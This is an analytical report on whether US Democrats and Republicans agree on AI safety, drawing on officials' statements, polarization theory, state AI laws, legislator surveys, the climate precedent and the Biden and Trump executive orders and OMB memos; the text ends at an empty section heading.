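# Is There a Bipartisan Consensus on Safe AI in the United States, and Where Is It Likely to Break Down?

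## What the claim of a bipartisan consensus says

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It became a serious subject of US federal policy in 2023, when President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order requiring developers of advanced AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the order the centerpiece of his AI policy. His administration also set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to study and test such systems. Donald Trump, a Republican, won back the presidency in November 2024 after promising to repeal the order. Around that election, several officials and advocates argued that both parties wanted AI safety, so the change of president would matter less than it seemed. Here, a bipartisan consensus means agreement by most people in both parties, not just a few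 members on each side.

### Who made the claim, and on what grounds

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, made the claim most directly. At a Reuters conference in New York on 10 December 2024, she was asked what would happen to the institute once Trump was in office, and replied that AI safety is a "fundamentally bipartisan issue". *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) quotes no more of her answer, but she presumably expected the institute, or at least its testing work, to last.

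Her grounds are easier to find. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), from August, Kelly had pointed to progress by both parties in the Senate on the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to authorize the institute formally. The bill mattered because the institute had been created by executive action, which a later president can undo, while only Congress can repeal a statute. Late in 2024, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found members of both parties in both chambers optimistic about making the institute permanent, Republicans more so than Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported similar views from the two leaders of the Senate AI Caucus. Mike Rounds, a Republican, praised the technical services of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards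 and Technology (NIST), and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, saw relative consensus in the Senate that NIST's role was important.

But according to the same reporting, Ted Cruz, the incoming Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order, and Vice President-elect JD Vance had warned that over-regulation would help only established companies. Both would have more say over AI policy than most of the Republicans who liked NIST. Kelly also headed an agency whose survival was in question, which is a reason to discount her confidence somewhat. She left in February 2025, when the institute's direction under Trump was still unclear, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Later that year, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

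The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had made a broader claim two months before Kelly. In *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024), dated 1 October, the group wrote that there was clear support in both parties "no matter how the election plays out". Its evidence was a passage on AI in Biden's speech to the United Nations General Assembly and a post on X by Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, about an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. This evidence is weak because Ivanka Trump held no office and the two were talking about different things. Biden spoke of human dignity and of dictators using AI against their people, while her post concerned the arrival of superhuman systems and lax security at the companies building them. The group also conceded that none of the bipartisan bills in Congress showed signs of passing.

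Five weeks later, after the election, the group wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) that it expected Trump to "radically scale back" the executive branch's efforts to define best practices for the industry. Both statements can be true only if the consensus covered the need for safety but not what the government should do about it.

Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan made a more careful version of the claim on 4 May 2026. Buchanan was Biden's White House adviser on AI. Ball was a senior policy adviser in Trump's White House and, according to the online magazine Persuasion, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. In their New York Times article, *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), they agreed that AI poses "immediate risks to national security" and that the government could take steps acceptable to both parties.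 AI Law Wiki (2026) lists tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) among their proposals. Two advisers who served opposing presidents and now back the same binding measure are better evidence than a speech and a post. Still, Ball and Buchanan were arguing for a consensus they thought possible, and their complaint that Washington lacked urgency suggests that the parties had not yet reached one.

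The most specific forecast came from outside government. Before the 2024 election, Brookings saw "general convergence" on catastrophic risks from frontier systems. It expected a second Trump administration to keep export controls and remain concerned about extreme harms, such as those from biotechnology, but to revoke Biden's executive order, end the legal duty to report test results, and pay less attention to civil rights.

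### Three meanings of "AI safety"

Much of the apparent agreement depends on what a speaker means by "safe AI." The term can mean preventing loss of human control, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can't easily stop them. It can also mean preventing misuse, where a person uses a working system to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The term also covers preventing everyday harms to users and to people software makes decisions about, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a teenager or a hiring program discriminating against applicants.

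The institute had a wide remit, which *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a CSIS paper, described as covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Kamala Harris, then vice president, supported that breadth. In a speech before the 2023 international summit on AI safety in Britain, she argued that harms to individual rights and well-being "also feel existential" to those who suffer them.

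Different groups favor these meanings. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes a quarrel between "doomers", who fear human extinction, and "ethicists", who study present harms. The ethicists' themes of labor, race and the environment are close to those of the contemporary left, while many doomers lean toward libertarians in the technology industry or national security hawks. A Republican who hears "AI safety" as the ethicists' program may reject the phrase and still want the government to test models for help with bioweapons. Ball made roughly this point in 2024, before he joined the White House. In a blog post that Bloomberg Government quoted, he wrote that many Republicans had been put off because they saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or as censorship by technology companies. He thought a Republican administration might find it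 easier to work on the major risks for that reason.

### Four parts of agreement, in three groups

Two parties can agree on safety in one respect and fight about it in another, so it helps to split agreement into four parts:

- *Aims*: whether the parties want the same outcome. It is hard to find a politician of either party who wants a chatbot to help someone make a nerve agent.
- *Priority*: whether they rank that outcome as highly against other goals. Two senators may both want safe models, and yet one will accept a three-month delay for testing while the other refuses, because a Chinese company could use the time to catch up.
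- *Means*: whether they accept the same policy tools. One senator wants a law that compels developers to hand over test results. The other is content with a promise.
- *Authority*: whether they agree on who should decide. Both may want compulsory tests and still fall out over whether Congress or the state of California writes the rules.

Agreement on aims is the least demanding of these, and the statements above mostly show agreement of this kind. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) found on the eve of the election that both candidates would pursue American dominance in technology, by different means. Their shared goal was dominance rather than safety, and where the two conflict, agreement on dominance can make safety a lower priority.

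Trump's statements in September 2026 concern how much priority AI safety should get and who should have authority over it, more than what its aims should be. After the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and in later posts he called AI risk a "HOAX". The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* quoted the posts and said the president's supporters had settled on beating China as their rationale. It also reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, headlined the same rally in Washington against unchecked AI.

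It also matters whose agreement is meant. Voters of both parties may give a pollster the same answer without caring enough about the subject to change their vote. Lawmakers may cosponsor a bill, which commits them to little, or vote for it on the record. Administrations agree when a new president keeps the last one's rules and agencies, whatever either says in speeches. Kelly was asked about the next administration and answered with evidence from the Senate, but a president can dismantle an agency that most senators like unless it is written into law. House members of both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, which shows that some lawmakers are willing to cooperate even when the White House is hostile. The caucus has a little over two dozen of the House's 435 members, so it doesn't show what most of either party thinks.

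### What would count for and against the claim

If the claim holds in its strong form, on all four parts and in all three groups, a president who repeals a predecessor's safeguards should replace them with similarly strong ones. Most legislators in both parties should support binding rules in roll-call votes, and states under either party should pass similar laws. Voters should give similar answers even when a question mentions a cost, and even after their own party's leader has taken a side. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people may agree on an issue only because their party leaders have not yet taken opposing sides.

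Evidence against the claim would include repeal without replacement, party-line votes, or a gap between Republican and Democratic voters that opens after the president has spoken. There were early signs against it when Kelly spoke. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform, quoted in The New York Review of Books, to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". In September 2026, The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* described "a developing right-wing consensus" that warnings of AI catastrophe are foolish or worse. The senior editor who wrote it disagreed with that consensus, as did a fellow senior editor. The consensus he described is one editor's impression, and polls are a better measure of it.

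Failed bills are harder to interpret. A bill that dies in Congress may have had majority support in both parties, since most bills die because time runs out or a minority blocks them. Some defeats also don't follow party lines. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Gavin Newsom, a Democratic governor, vetoed it, while Elon Musk supported it. A split within both parties is neither a consensus nor a partisan divide, and it would need a different remedy than a partisan divide would.

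### How a federal rule becomes law

A bill can pass the House of Representatives with a simple majority, but in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes. Senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 votes. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) notes that a senator once had to keep talking to hold up a bill but can now simply object. Most appointments need only 51 votes, as do budget bills on taxes and spending, but the strict limits on what those bills can contain would probably exclude a law on testing AI models. A simple majority of senators could also vote to abolish the filibuster.

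The president may then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers.

Because these steps stop so many bills, lawmakers often try to attach their proposals to a bill that has to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Supporters of the AI Safety Institute hoped to use it in 2024. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties were trying that month to add limits on chip sales to China, with the backing of both House leaders.

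A federal law can also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can bar them from imposing stricter rules. This choice can divide people who otherwise agree. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act together, and by late 2026 Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, which also included audits and wider incident reporting, and that she might go ahead without him.

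### Who holds power from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which prices, the Iran war and corruption were major concerns for voters. By 24 November they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They will hold 56 Senate seats, the party's largest majority there since 2009 according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). They will also hold 30 of the 50 governorships, their first majority since 2011.

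None of this takes effect in Washington before January. Until then, Republicans Mike Johnson and John Thune remain House speaker and Senate majority leader, so they still manage the 2026 defense bill. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become speaker if his colleagues elect him on 3 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over a challenger who wanted to abolish the filibuster. Schumer has not committed to keeping or ending it.

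Trump keeps his veto until he leaves office in January 2029, and on election night he vowed to use it on Democratic bills, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. An AI safety law in the next two years will need at least four Republican senators while the filibuster stands, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republicans in both chambers to override his veto. Trump told the New York Times, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," but added that he was open to working with Democrats if they had good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

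## How new issues become partisan: theory and the first state laws

An AI safety law would need votes from both parties to pass in 2027 or 2028, so its chances depend heavily on whether the agreement that Kelly and others saw will last or exists only because the issue is new. Political scientists have studied how new issues become partisan, and the first state laws on AI, from 2019 to 2022, let them observe the process from near its start.

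### Why a new issue starts without party lines

On an old issue such as taxes or abortion, a legislator can often tell how she will vote from the title of the bill. She knows which groups support it, where her party's leaders stand and how her voters will react. She knows none of this when the issue is new. People haven't agreed on what the problem is, so the same software can be seen as a remedy for slow, inconsistent judges or as a new source of bias. Party leaders haven't yet sent cues, the signals that tell supporters which side to take. Companies and campaign groups are still working out their interests, so there are no fixed coalitions for her to join or offend.

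In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) argue that early agreement on AI came from these conditions and from politicians who made good use of them, rather than from the technology itself. If they are right, bipartisan votes from those years are weak evidence about what happens once party cues appear.

According to a related theory, issue ownership, voters tend to believe that one party handles a given issue better, and that party gains by talking about it while the other prefers to change the subject. Neither party owned AI in 2019. A party that wants to claim it has to send cues that show how it differs from its rival. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported an attempt of this kind in January 2026. Eleven groups wrote to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that his party must offer an AI policy that "breaks with Trump's deregulatory vision", and an adviser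 to a progressive House member said many Democrats in Congress saw AI as a winning issue. Polls can measure whether voters have come to trust one party more on AI.

### The four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can start a party fight over a new issue, including competing definitions of the problem. If a sponsor presents AI as a new problem, for example because nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions, legislators of both parties may want to fix it. But if the sponsor says that AI makes racial discrimination worse, they tend to fall back on their existing positions on race. The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. Few legislators object on principle to requiring a company to tell people that it uses AI, but a proposal to create a new regulator restarts the argument over the size of government.

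The groups that turn up to support or oppose a bill also matter, because legislators may treat the mere presence of a civil rights group or a chamber of commerce as a cue. Academics are less likely to have this effect. Finally, a sponsor can attach AI to an established policy area, such as policing or insurance, and the bill then takes on that area's existing party conflict.

Political scientists call such an area a subsystem. It has its own committees, lobbies and long-running disputes. AI touches many of them, so a sponsor has some choice about where a bill belongs, and Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the friendliest area "subsystem shopping". In 2022, for example, Colorado's legislature took up a bill to restrict facial recognition. It covered schools as well as police, which made it partly an education bill, and Republicans didn't unite against it as they might have done against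 a bill about policing alone. (In venue shopping, a better-known tactic, campaigners choose the institution instead, for instance by going to court when the legislature is hostile.)

### What state legislators said

To test the theory, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

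The parties were close on broad aims. Almost everyone (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The table gives the percentages that Jacobson and colleagues report by party.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
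| Would support a law on data privacy | 70 | 61 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |
| Government should oversee AI but not formally regulate it | 33 | 53 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51 | 18 |
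| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

Another 8% of Republicans wanted to leave regulation to the industry. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support more AI expertise and capacity in government. This is a bad sign for hopes about the AI Safety Institute, whose whole purpose was government expertise, though the Republicans in Congress who liked the institute in 2024 evidently felt differently. Asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Both parties placed academics second, on average, for advice on AI's ethical and social effects.

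These answers came from roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gaps on formal regulation, police and weapons are well above that. The small gaps don't establish agreement, because a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected in a sample this size. Legislators who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than those who don't.

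### Four laws in three states

The researchers also traced four state laws through hearings and votes. One was Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. In committee, one opponent denied that the tools discriminated by nationality, and a spokesman for the state's criminal defense lawyers thought bias in the existing bail system was a more real problem. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave each factor. Lawmakers removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the documents behind the tools, and passed the bill unanimously.

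The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped with the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so this established industry wanted to regulate the new technology that threatened it. Republicans who listen to business therefore won't always hear arguments against regulation.

In the same year, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no means of enforcement, and one Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as a minimal burden, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against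 it.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on weak rules of this kind is a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a notice requirement because they can't get more, or as a step towards something stronger. Republicans may accept it because it costs business little and implicitly approves the use of AI. Representative Flowers, a Democrat in Illinois, worried that employers could use the notice as cover while the software went on discriminating. On this reading, the two parties voted for the same rule but expected it to lead to different outcomes, and they can't both be right.

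The sharpest contrast is between two Colorado bills. A 2021 bill requiring insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report the results passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed it or wanted radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Republicans split a year later on the facial recognition bill, which paused new purchases by police and schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor of it, and the association of police chiefs itself favored a pause on buying more. Only an industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, testified against it.

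The comparison fits the theory but can't show which trigger was responsible, because the subject, the witnesses, the lobbies and the target of the rule (private insurers in one case, public bodies in the other) all changed at once. It also complicates the idea that Republicans resist hard rules, since a pause on purchases is at least as intrusive as self-testing but won more Republican votes. Because the comparison includes only bills that became law, it can't show how often a party fight killed a bill earlier on.

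### How legislators voted

Roll-call votes, which record each legislator's choice, are a better check because there are more of them. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) collected over 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Two readers sorted the bills by content. Some protected consumers, for example by limiting how agencies could use facial recognition on the public. The rest mostly concerned economic development, such as a Utah bill to bring universities and companies together on AI projects.

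On consumer protection bills, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. Votes on the other bills followed no clear party pattern. So legislators divided more over what a bill did than over AI itself, as one would expect if party conflict starts with how a bill defines the problem and which tools it uses.

An 84% chance of a yes vote is still very high, but the figure probably makes the parties look closer than they were. Leaders seldom bring a bill to a final vote unless they expect it to pass, so the bills that one party disliked most may never have reached the floor.

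Parinandi and colleagues also compared the partisan divide in votes on AI with the divide on all other issues. AI votes started out less partisan than average but were more partisan than average by 2022. The researchers do not offer a strong theory for the change, and with only 32 roll calls over four years, a few contested bills could account for much of the rise.

In August 2025, Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that the study was already dated. He now saw politicians of both parties competing for AI investment, and "a lot more hesitancy among Democrats" to regulate the industry. His example was Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who wants to make his state a hub for data centers. This is also bipartisan agreement, but on the value of AI investment, and it could make safety a lower priority for both parties. On the same podcast,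 Heonuk Ha, who has studied AI bills in Congress, said Democrats leaned towards education and public welfare and Republicans towards national security and defense. If so, the parties had begun to define the problem differently even where both wanted to act.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Nearly all of this evidence comes from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and cities before and after the release, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the partisan gap narrowed from 32 points to 16.

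This is the best early evidence that a shock can bring the parties together, but it isn't conclusive. The two waves surveyed different people, and the difference between the Republican and Democratic shifts was not statistically significant, so some of the narrowing may be due to chance.

The gap also reappeared when the questions became specific. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less supportive of almost every policy they were asked about, including bias audits for hiring software and rules to make deployed systems "safe, robust, and fair". These safety rules were less partisan than proposals to redistribute money. Party made nearly three times as much difference to views on a universal basic income as to views on the safety rules, and there was no significant party difference on stricter data privacy.

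More than half of these officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. People who feel this way have some reason to follow their party once it takes a position. Experiments can test whether they do by showing people a party's position before asking for their own.

### The climate precedent

US climate policy is the obvious example of early agreement that did not last. TIME's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here's What Changed* recounts that George H.W. Bush, the Republican nominee for president in 1988, called for action on climate change in a Michigan campaign speech. The Reagan administration, then in office, had been open to government action, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. Tim Wirth, a former Democratic senator, recalled to infonews.ca that "a lot of Republicans were involved" in those years.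 The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016) notes that Barack Obama and John McCain still had nearly identical positions on the issue in 2008. Legislation then stalled, opinion polarized, and by 2016 Trump, the Republican nominee, was calling climate change a hoax.

Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became an increasingly important predictor of concern about the environment. Voters seemed to divide by party only as they acquired information and learned where party elites stood. This weakens the case for relying on public education to protect a consensus, since better-informed voters are also more likely to know their party's position.

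Voters can also respond to cues from the opposing party. *Party Cues in the News*, which draws on nearly 200 opinion polls, links growing Republican skepticism about climate science to messages from party elites, especially Democrats. It attributes the skepticism to a backlash in which Republicans heard Democrats take up the cause and moved away from it. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, even a sincere Democratic campaign for AI safety could reduce Republican support for it.

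On both AI and climate change, voters have to rely on experts about harms that mostly lie in the future, and leaders of the two parties sounded similar at first. In September 2026, Trump used the same word for AI risk that he had used for climate change. But climate rules threaten the core business of a few industries, especially coal and oil, while businesses are on opposing sides over AI, as the bail insurers showed. Both parties are also courting AI investment, so it is less clear which of them would become the industry's party. And a cyberattack by an AI system is easier to tie to a specific date and victim than a rise in average temperature, which might keep more Republicans worried.

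On climate, twenty years passed between Bush's speech and the McCain campaign, so we can infer little about how AI will turn out from the few years of relative calm after ChatGPT. People also pick climate as an example because the agreement collapsed. It shows that early agreement can be lost, but to know how often this happens, one would need to look at many new issues, including the forgotten ones that never became partisan.

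### The case that AI cuts across the parties

Some observers doubt that AI will follow this path. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, saw a new battle between optimists and skeptics about AI regulation, with quickly shifting alliances. Saunders (2026) argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI divides each party. David Primo, a political scientist quoted in WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026), said that big tech had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right".

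The states provide good evidence for this. In early 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, both wanted limits on companion chatbots for minors. Democrats in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma proposed temporary bans on data centers. Trump had already issued an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI on their own. A theory that gives so much weight to cues has to explain why these Republicans ignored a clear one from their party's leader.

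The subject matter may partly explain this. Protecting children and keeping electricity bills down are local, concrete aims that neither party wants to be seen opposing, and they have little to do with dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Most of these measures were also only proposals, and voting against the party is much riskier for a politician than making a proposal.

Voting records can help separate the two views. If AI cuts across the parties, both should split on the same bills. If the triggers work as Jacobson and colleagues describe, the parties should move apart. The early votes fit neither pattern neatly. On consumer protection, Democrats were almost unanimous while Republicans split. A united party can pass laws with the help of a divided one, but only while the divided party's leaders let their members vote as they like.

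### Where the theory predicts a break

Applied to AI safety, the theory and the early state evidence lead to some fairly definite expectations:

- Bills about a new danger, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, should keep votes from both parties for longer than bills about discrimination.
- Support should weaken when lawmakers go beyond notices and disclosure to compulsory tests, penalties or a larger agency. State legislators were already about 30 points apart on formal regulation and on government expertise before ChatGPT.
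- Republicans should drop away when the companies that build AI and the companies that use it lobby together against a bill. They are more likely to stay when business is divided, or when an established industry wants protection from AI.
- Police and military uses should divide the parties more than privacy or self-driving cars.
- The partisan gap should widen after a president takes a side, or after one party starts to campaign on AI as its own issue. If Republican voters and lawmakers keep supporting binding rules after Trump has attacked them, the theory is in trouble.

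The theory gives much less guidance on how legislators will divide over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. States passed these early laws before Congress considered a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, so no legislator had to weigh their party's view of regulation against their own state's power to regulate. A Republican who dislikes both AI rules and federal interference could support or oppose a moratorium.

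## Executive orders and agencies across three presidential terms

An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies under him. A later president can cancel it without Congress, so Trump was free to drop nearly everything Biden had ordered on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. That makes executive orders the most direct test of Kelly's claim. But two of the three terms are Trump's, so continuity between those two is weak evidence of agreement between the parties. The relevant evidence is what Trump did with the rules Biden made in between.

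### Repeal and replacement

Trump signed the first of these orders in December 2020, weeks before he left office. It covered only the government's own use of AI and placed no duties on companies. Agencies had to choose systems that were lawful, accurate and safe, keep monitoring them, and publish a list of what they used. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the order as the government's first set of AI principles. Biden left it in force.

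Biden's own Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went much further. Its strictest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The provision required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that no known model had then reached. They also had to report how they protected the finished model against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order didn't let the government block a release because of bad results.

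Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back. Three days later he signed a much shorter replacement, Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever stood in the way of that goal, and write an action plan within 180 days. The new order placed no duties on developers. The administration later took credit for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It did eliminate the reporting duty, but several other Biden policies survived.

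The resulting AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes its main theme as the national security and economic imperative of winning the AI race. The plan called for removing regulations that slow the industry down, but it also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, as well as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could be used to build a pathogen. So preventing misuse and keeping control of AI systems were still aims six months after the repeal. However, the plan only made recommendations to agencies and did not bind AI companies.

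The table compares the main safeguards at the end of Biden's term with those in force in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | January 2025, under Biden | December 2026, under Trump | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models before release | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, through CAISI and a review of hacking ability led by security agencies | Kept and renamed, but CAISI has stopped publishing its findings |
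| Developers' duty to report safety tests to the government | Compulsory for the largest models | No federal duty | Dropped |
| Safeguards for high-impact federal uses of AI | Compulsory for agencies | Compulsory for agencies | Mostly kept |
| Public list of federal uses | Compulsory for agencies | Compulsory for agencies | Kept |
| Equity protections in federal uses | Cover unlawful discrimination and wider disparities | Cover unlawful discrimination only | Weakened |
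| Notice to people affected by a high-impact federal use | Compulsory for agencies | No duty in the new memo | Dropped |
| Safety promises by leading companies | Voluntary commitments from 2023 | Voluntary accord of September 2026 | Replaced, with more detail on audits and boards |

### What agencies must do before they use AI

Most of the continuity concerns the government's own use of AI. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued binding instructions on that use in a 2024 memo, M-24-10. Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst compared the two memos and found five points of agreement, although the Action Plan presented the new one as a cut in "onerous rules".

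Both memos call for stricter treatment of certain uses of AI, including assessing criminal risk, deciding on requests for federal services, and helping with health care, employment or critical infrastructure. Biden's memo called these uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and Trump's merged the two groups into "high-impact". The memos also create the same chain of responsibility, with a chief AI officer in each agency, a council where agencies coordinate, and OMB above them.

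The most demanding point of agreement is that agencies may not use a high-impact system until certain safeguards are in place, unless they get an extension or a waiver. The required safeguards are also largely the same: testing, an impact assessment, independent review, public consultation, continued monitoring, human oversight, a way to appeal, and steps against unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses. For 2024 they listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them as high-impact.

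Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags suspicious claims. Under either memo, it would have to test the software, assess its likely effects, get an independent review, and let people appeal to a human. Biden's memo would also have required it to tell claimants that AI was involved. Trump's memo drops this requirement, and that is one of the two disagreements Friedler and Selbst found between the memos. Claimants could still appeal, but that right is of limited use to someone who lost a benefit and doesn't know that software contributed to the decision.

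In the early state laws, the parties agreed on notice more easily than on testing, so it is surprising that a Republican administration kept the testing and dropped the notice. One possible reason is that notice helps individuals contest decisions. Friedler and Selbst see its removal as part of a turn from individual rights towards managing risk. It also matters that the memos apply to government agencies, since a Republican can accept strict testing there without imposing anything on private business.

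Part of the continuity also comes from Congress. A 2020 law directs OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 law requires the inventories, so Trump could not have abandoned either on his own. But these laws don't explain why he kept the ban on using a high-impact system before its safeguards are ready. He seems to have chosen to keep it, which is the best evidence in these documents that the two administrations agreed on means as well as aims.

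Friedler worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, so she had little reason to exaggerate how much of it Trump preserved. But she and Selbst were looking for common ground that legislators could build on. They also warn that the Trump administration often disregards written legal requirements, and they published in August 2025, only four months after the new memo. Their comparison is good evidence of what agencies are supposed to do, but it doesn't show how many waivers agencies have granted or how carefully anyone has tested the 227 high-impact systems.

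### Equity and "woke AI"

The other disagreement is over equity. Under Biden's memo, agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and also those that "decrease equity as a result of the government's use of the AI". Trump's memo requires them to address only discrimination that other laws forbid.

Even that smaller duty is weaker than it looks. Friedler and Selbst note that Trump separately ordered the government to disregard disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. For example, software that never sees an applicant's race may still reject more Black applicants because it gives weight to their zip codes. AI commonly discriminates this way, since few developers would tell a program to use race directly, and an agency that looks only for intentional discrimination will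 probably miss it. So although both memos require steps against unlawful discrimination in similar words, the duties differ considerably in scope.

In July 2025, alongside the Action Plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It aims to stop agencies from buying or using language models that developers have built to promote diversity, equity and inclusion in their answers. The White House fact sheet described the target as "ideological biases or social agendas". The Action Plan also recommended removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's AI risk guidelines.

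Both parties oppose bias in AI, but they worry about different kinds. Biden's officials worried about software that treats minorities worse, while Trump's worried about models that favor progressive views. A rule against the first kind may even count as an example of the second, because a developer who adjusts a model to treat groups more equally could be accused of giving it a social agenda. This is the clearest partisan split in the executive documents, and Jacobson and colleagues' theory would predict it, because the underlying argument is an old one about race and discrimination.

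The "woke AI" order is also a partial exception to the administration's dislike of rules for AI companies. It attaches conditions to federal contracts, which companies have to consider if they want to sell models to the government. The administration used the order to put pressure on developers over political bias, but a year later it only asked them to let the government check their models for hacking ability.

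### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

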